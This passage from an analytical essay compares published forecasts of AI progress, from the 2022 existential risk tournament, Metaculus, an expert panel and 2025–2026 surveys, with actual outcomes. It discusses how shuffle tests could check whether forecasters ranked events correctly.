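Even someone following the field closely in 2026 underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. In January, Planned Obsolescence gave AI about a 20% chance of producing a paper worthy of a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by December. In August, it judged that AI had beaten this forecast "in spirit". Its forecasts for games were more accurate, and those for practical errands more accurate still. AI agents were well short of top human players at the card game Slay the Spire, and no agent was anywhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests.

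One reason may be that mathematics is unusually easy to check. A program can verify a formal proof, so an AI system can make many attempts and learn which ones worked. Planned Obsolescence argues more generally that forecasters pick tasks that are easy to specify, and that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a computer can check a game of Angry Birds just as easily. The labs' choice of what to work on probably explains the rest. The 2016 survey began two months after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, when AI researchers mainly tested their systems on games. Labs later moved to language models, which turned out to be useful for mathematics and gave them little reason to return to the game milestones they hadn't reached.

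If that is right, the experts may have judged the difficulty of the games fairly well but misjudged what the field would work on. That wouldn't explain the forecasts for mathematics, where a 10% chance of feasibility within ten years was too low regardless of what the labs worked on.

The error also complicates the idea that a layperson's common sense explains the experts' success. Any outsider would have put the four milestones with 10% forecasts near the end of the list, yet on the public reading, two of them had happened by 2026. Experts and outsiders both assumed that what is hard for people would be hard for AI, which was wrong for mathematics.

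## What forecasting tournaments and panels add

Each researcher in the 2016 milestone survey gave dates for only four tasks, so Levermore could score only the group's medians. In a forecasting tournament, the organizers can score individuals because each person answers many questions, usually about a number or an event they can look up later. The organizers can also compare experts with the public, with simple rules and with *superforecasters*, who have a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts but may know little about the subject. The published analyses below measure accuracy in other ways, so the reassignments, pair counts and p-values are new calculations.

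### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The questions covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The tournament had four stages, and participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to give arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

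By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

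The Institute also compared participants with two simple rules. A *no-change forecast* keeps a quantity at its current value, and a *trend forecast* extends its recent rate of change. Individual forecasters failed to beat either, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Always forecasting "no tornado" likewise scored well in 1884 because tornadoes are rare.

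The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast.

Forecasters can lose to these rules even if they put the events in the right order, because a no-change forecast can win just by being closer to the overall level of the outcomes. A trend forecast also ranks the events, since it predicts larger changes for quantities that have been moving faster. It could therefore do better than shuffled versions of itself without any expertise, so a tester should run trend forecasts through the same shuffle as the experts' forecasts and see whether the experts do better.

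### Four surprises in AI

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the results AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
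| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each figure is the chance of a result at least as strong as the actual one by that date, a forecaster with the right expectations would average 50%, not close to 100%, because results would beat the middle of the expected range half the time. With four independent questions, that forecaster would average as low as the experts did about 4% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters did about 0.1% of the time. But the same advances in language models drove all four results, so this is closer to one surprise than to four, and one surprise at 25%, or even at 10%, is not strong evidence against the forecasters.

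Shuffling the forecasts doesn't change this error in their overall level, and it can't test whether these four forecasts are in the right order either. All four events happened, so the experts score 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82 in all 24 arrangements. Even if two of the events hadn't happened, one shuffle in six would assign the two highest forecasts to the two that did.

Both groups ranked QuALITY as the most likely of the four results and the Olympiad gold as the least likely, and they disagreed only on the order of MATH and MMLU. So the experts scored better on these questions because they gave higher probabilities overall, and their better score is weak evidence that they understood the differences between the tasks any better.

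### Shuffling all 38 questions

Shuffling the forecasts across all 38 questions would give the test more power. If the questions were independent, the test would detect a true correlation of about 0.40 four times in five. But many of the answers are numbers in different units, and a forecast in dollars per kilogram makes no sense for a question about a mathematics contest. The tester would first have to turn each question into a yes-or-no event by choosing a threshold.

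The choice of thresholds could easily make the test too lenient. Suppose the tester picks four AI targets that were all met and four climate targets that were all missed. A forecaster who knows only that AI moves faster than carbon capture gives 60% to every AI target and 20% to every climate target. These forecasts score 0.10, against 0.30 for the average shuffle, and only one arrangement in 70 does as well. Shuffling only within each subject removes the whole advantage, as it does with other pooled lists of unlike events.

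The tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

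The participants' pessimism is an error of level when the list contains only AI questions, but it becomes partly an error of ordering when the list also includes climate questions, because they rated AI too low relative to climate technology. Ordering errors can also occur among AI questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in an earlier tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

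One solution is to set each threshold at the trend forecast, so that every event becomes "this quantity will exceed its trend". Knowing that AI moves quickly then doesn't help, because its trend is already steep. The forecaster has to know which quantities will speed up. The method requires each person's full range of forecasts, or at least enough of it to get a probability at the threshold.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. Researchers may then be able to tell whether accuracy over five to eight years is a better measure of a person's judgment than accuracy over three. So far, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions has barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risks, so it is little help in deciding whose estimates to trust.

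### Metaculus's record on AI questions

An older record from Metaculus is better suited to a shuffle because it includes 64 settled yes-or-no questions about AI. More than 2,000 people made about 10,500 forecasts on them. The platform's community forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent answers, had a Brier score of 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, scored 0.182.

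Critics had called the community's performance close to chance, partly because it scored 0.237 on a smaller set of questions. Metaculus replied that a score near 0.25 need not mean ignorance. If an event has a 40% chance and a forecaster says 40%, the expected score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and nobody could improve on that without further information. More generally, a forecaster who states the true chance p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 whenever p is between about 30% and 70%. Metaculus also simulated outcomes for the 64 questions, assuming that the community's probabilities were exactly right. In nearly a quarter of the simulations, the community scored worse than 0.207.

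This is a good answer to the charge of ignorance, but it doesn't show that the community knew which events would happen. If 29% or 71% of the 64 events happened, giving every question that base rate as its probability would also score 0.207 by the same formula. A base-rate forecast would match the weighted forecast's 0.182 if the base rate were about 24% or 76%. A forecast can therefore beat "always 50%" by matching the overall share of events that happen, by giving higher probabilities to the events that happen, or by doing both.

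Metaculus also scored forecasts of 88 numerical quantities with the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. The community scored 0.096, against 0.172 for treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Metaculus found that luck would produce a lead this large less than 0.1% of the time. But this is a weak comparison, because most quantities don't jump to a random point in their range. A forecast of no change or a continued trend would be much harder to beat.

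Metaculus makes its data available through an API, so outsiders could run the shuffle. Metaculus averages each question's score over the whole time it was open, including late forecasts made when the answer was nearly obvious. The shuffle should instead use one forecast per question, taken the same length of time before the outcome became known. Because the 64 questions range from export bans to hardware, testers should shuffle forecasts only among questions on the same subject. If they could shuffle freely and the events were independent, 64 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.31.

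### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its three groups of respondents, which are experts (including computer scientists and economists), superforecasters and members of the public. The project is young and most of its forecasts are for 2030 or later, but a few short-term ones can already be compared with what happened.

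| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | 14% (median expert) | 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

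The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030. But the gap is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five, and the experts' 14% meant about two.

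The length of a software task is the time it takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best AI result was 1.5 hours when its survey opened on 20 April. Three days before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model doubled that to 3 hours, so the panel's forecasts for the end of the year had nearly come true in May.

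*AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares these and other forecasts with events up to October 2026 and finds that nearly all were too slow. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most of the others, expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

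The largest miss was again in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd's explanation of his own errors shows a weakness of trend forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He therefore often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. A rule that extends "the trend" needs a starting date for that trend, chosen before the outcomes are known.

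All this evidence is about the overall level of the forecasts. A different panel made the same error three years later, so the 2022 tournament's underestimate of AI is harder to attribute to bad luck. But if a tester asked whether each quantity beat its median forecast, the answer would nearly always be yes, so shuffling the forecasts would again barely change their score.

The panel could eventually provide a good test of ordering. It publishes results for each question, and the public answers the same questions as the experts, so a tester could apply the same shuffle to both groups' medians. The groups' forecasts already differ in level. The median expert expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Superforecasters are less cautious than experts on this question, although in 2022 they were far more cautious about AI.

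A tester should leave out questions that the panel itself will decide. For example, the panel asks when more than half of its members will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, so the outcome will depend on their opinions as well as on what AI can do. Such questions are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers found an error in how it presented one.

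### Forecasts for 2025

In the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected forecasts on eleven questions about the coming year. The 421 respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They were not typical AI researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with the outcomes, including these four benchmarks:

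| Benchmark | Best score at the start | After o3 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was closer to the outcome than a no-change forecast on all four benchmarks, and on a fifth that uses a different scale. No-change forecasts did well in the 2022 tournament, but they predict AI benchmarks poorly.

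The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by accident, because it pooled two groups whose median forecasts missed in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

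The survey gives little evidence that the respondents could predict the order of the final scores. They ordered five of the six pairs correctly, but the order they predicted was the same as the order of the scores at the start of the survey, so anyone who copied the starting order would have done as well.

Predicting which benchmark would *improve* most is a better test, but the result depends on the starting scores. When improvement is measured from the scores at the start, the respondents ordered three of the six pairs correctly, which is the average for random guessing. When it is measured from the scores after o3, they ordered five correctly, but random guessing would do at least that well one time in six.

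The questions about risk have the same problem as the tournament's four AI results. Respondents gave OpenAI a 60% chance of raising its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for AI acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, and every shuffle gives the same score. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its ratings.)

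The respondents' clearest ordering error was expecting public concern about technology to grow by a larger factor than AI companies' revenue. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow 3.4-fold, from $4.7 billion to $16 billion. They expected the share of Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem to grow at least fourfold, to 2%. Revenue grew more than sixfold, to $30.4 billion, while the share reached about 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that people picked a small round number for public concern, which would make the error a sign of carelessness more than of mistaken beliefs.

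About a third of the respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 70% to 87% of the time for the benchmarks but only 58% of the time for revenue. These results are useful evidence about the level of the forecasts and their stated uncertainty, and a shuffle would add nothing to that evidence. The published medians allow the rough checks above, but eleven questions of such different kinds are too few for a proper shuffle.

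### Forecasts for 2026

Shuffling the ten forecasts that Planned Obsolescence made in January 2026 gives a result that depends on one disputed task. The forecasts seem well suited to a shuffle because they cover five fields, each with one task given about an 80% chance of happening during the year and a harder one given about 20%. When Planned Obsolescence scored them in August, AI had clearly or probably done three of the 80% tasks, which were finishing a Pokémon game, making a simple visual novel and solving the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad. If only those three count, the Brier score is 0.16 and one shuffle in 12 scores at least as well. If the disputed mathematics paper, a 20% task, also counts, the score is 0.22 and about one shuffle in four scores at least as well.

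But a low p-value here would show very little, because the forecaster chose the second task in each pair to be harder. A wedding for 100 guests, for example, is obviously harder to organize than a child's birthday party for 20. Every field also has the same two probabilities, so the forecasts don't rank fields such as mathematics and logistics against each other. The forecaster used her knowledge to choose tasks at the right level of difficulty. She concluded that AI was reaching the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

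The scenario *AI 2027*, which describes a very rapid rise to superhuman AI, makes exact predictions but gives no probabilities for them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Like Levermore's stretching of the experts' dates, this single multiplier measures the pace of events but not their order. The estimate also depends on how the graders average the predictions. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, and counting each prediction equally raises the average from about 65% to 75%.

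The separate results give some information about whether the scenario ranked growth rates in the right order. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified rose only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. The project has published all its quantitative predictions and their outcomes in a spreadsheet, so a tester could compare the predicted order of growth rates with the actual order. The tester would have to reassign the seven computing predictions as a group, which would leave a very short list.

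The State of AI Report has a longer record. Its team graded 59 predictions from the reports of 2018 to 2024 and counted 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. Of ten predictions made in 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. The dataset is free to download, but shuffling the predictions would change nothing because each one states that something will happen without giving a probability. To make such a list testable, the team would only need to write a probability beside each prediction before the year begins.
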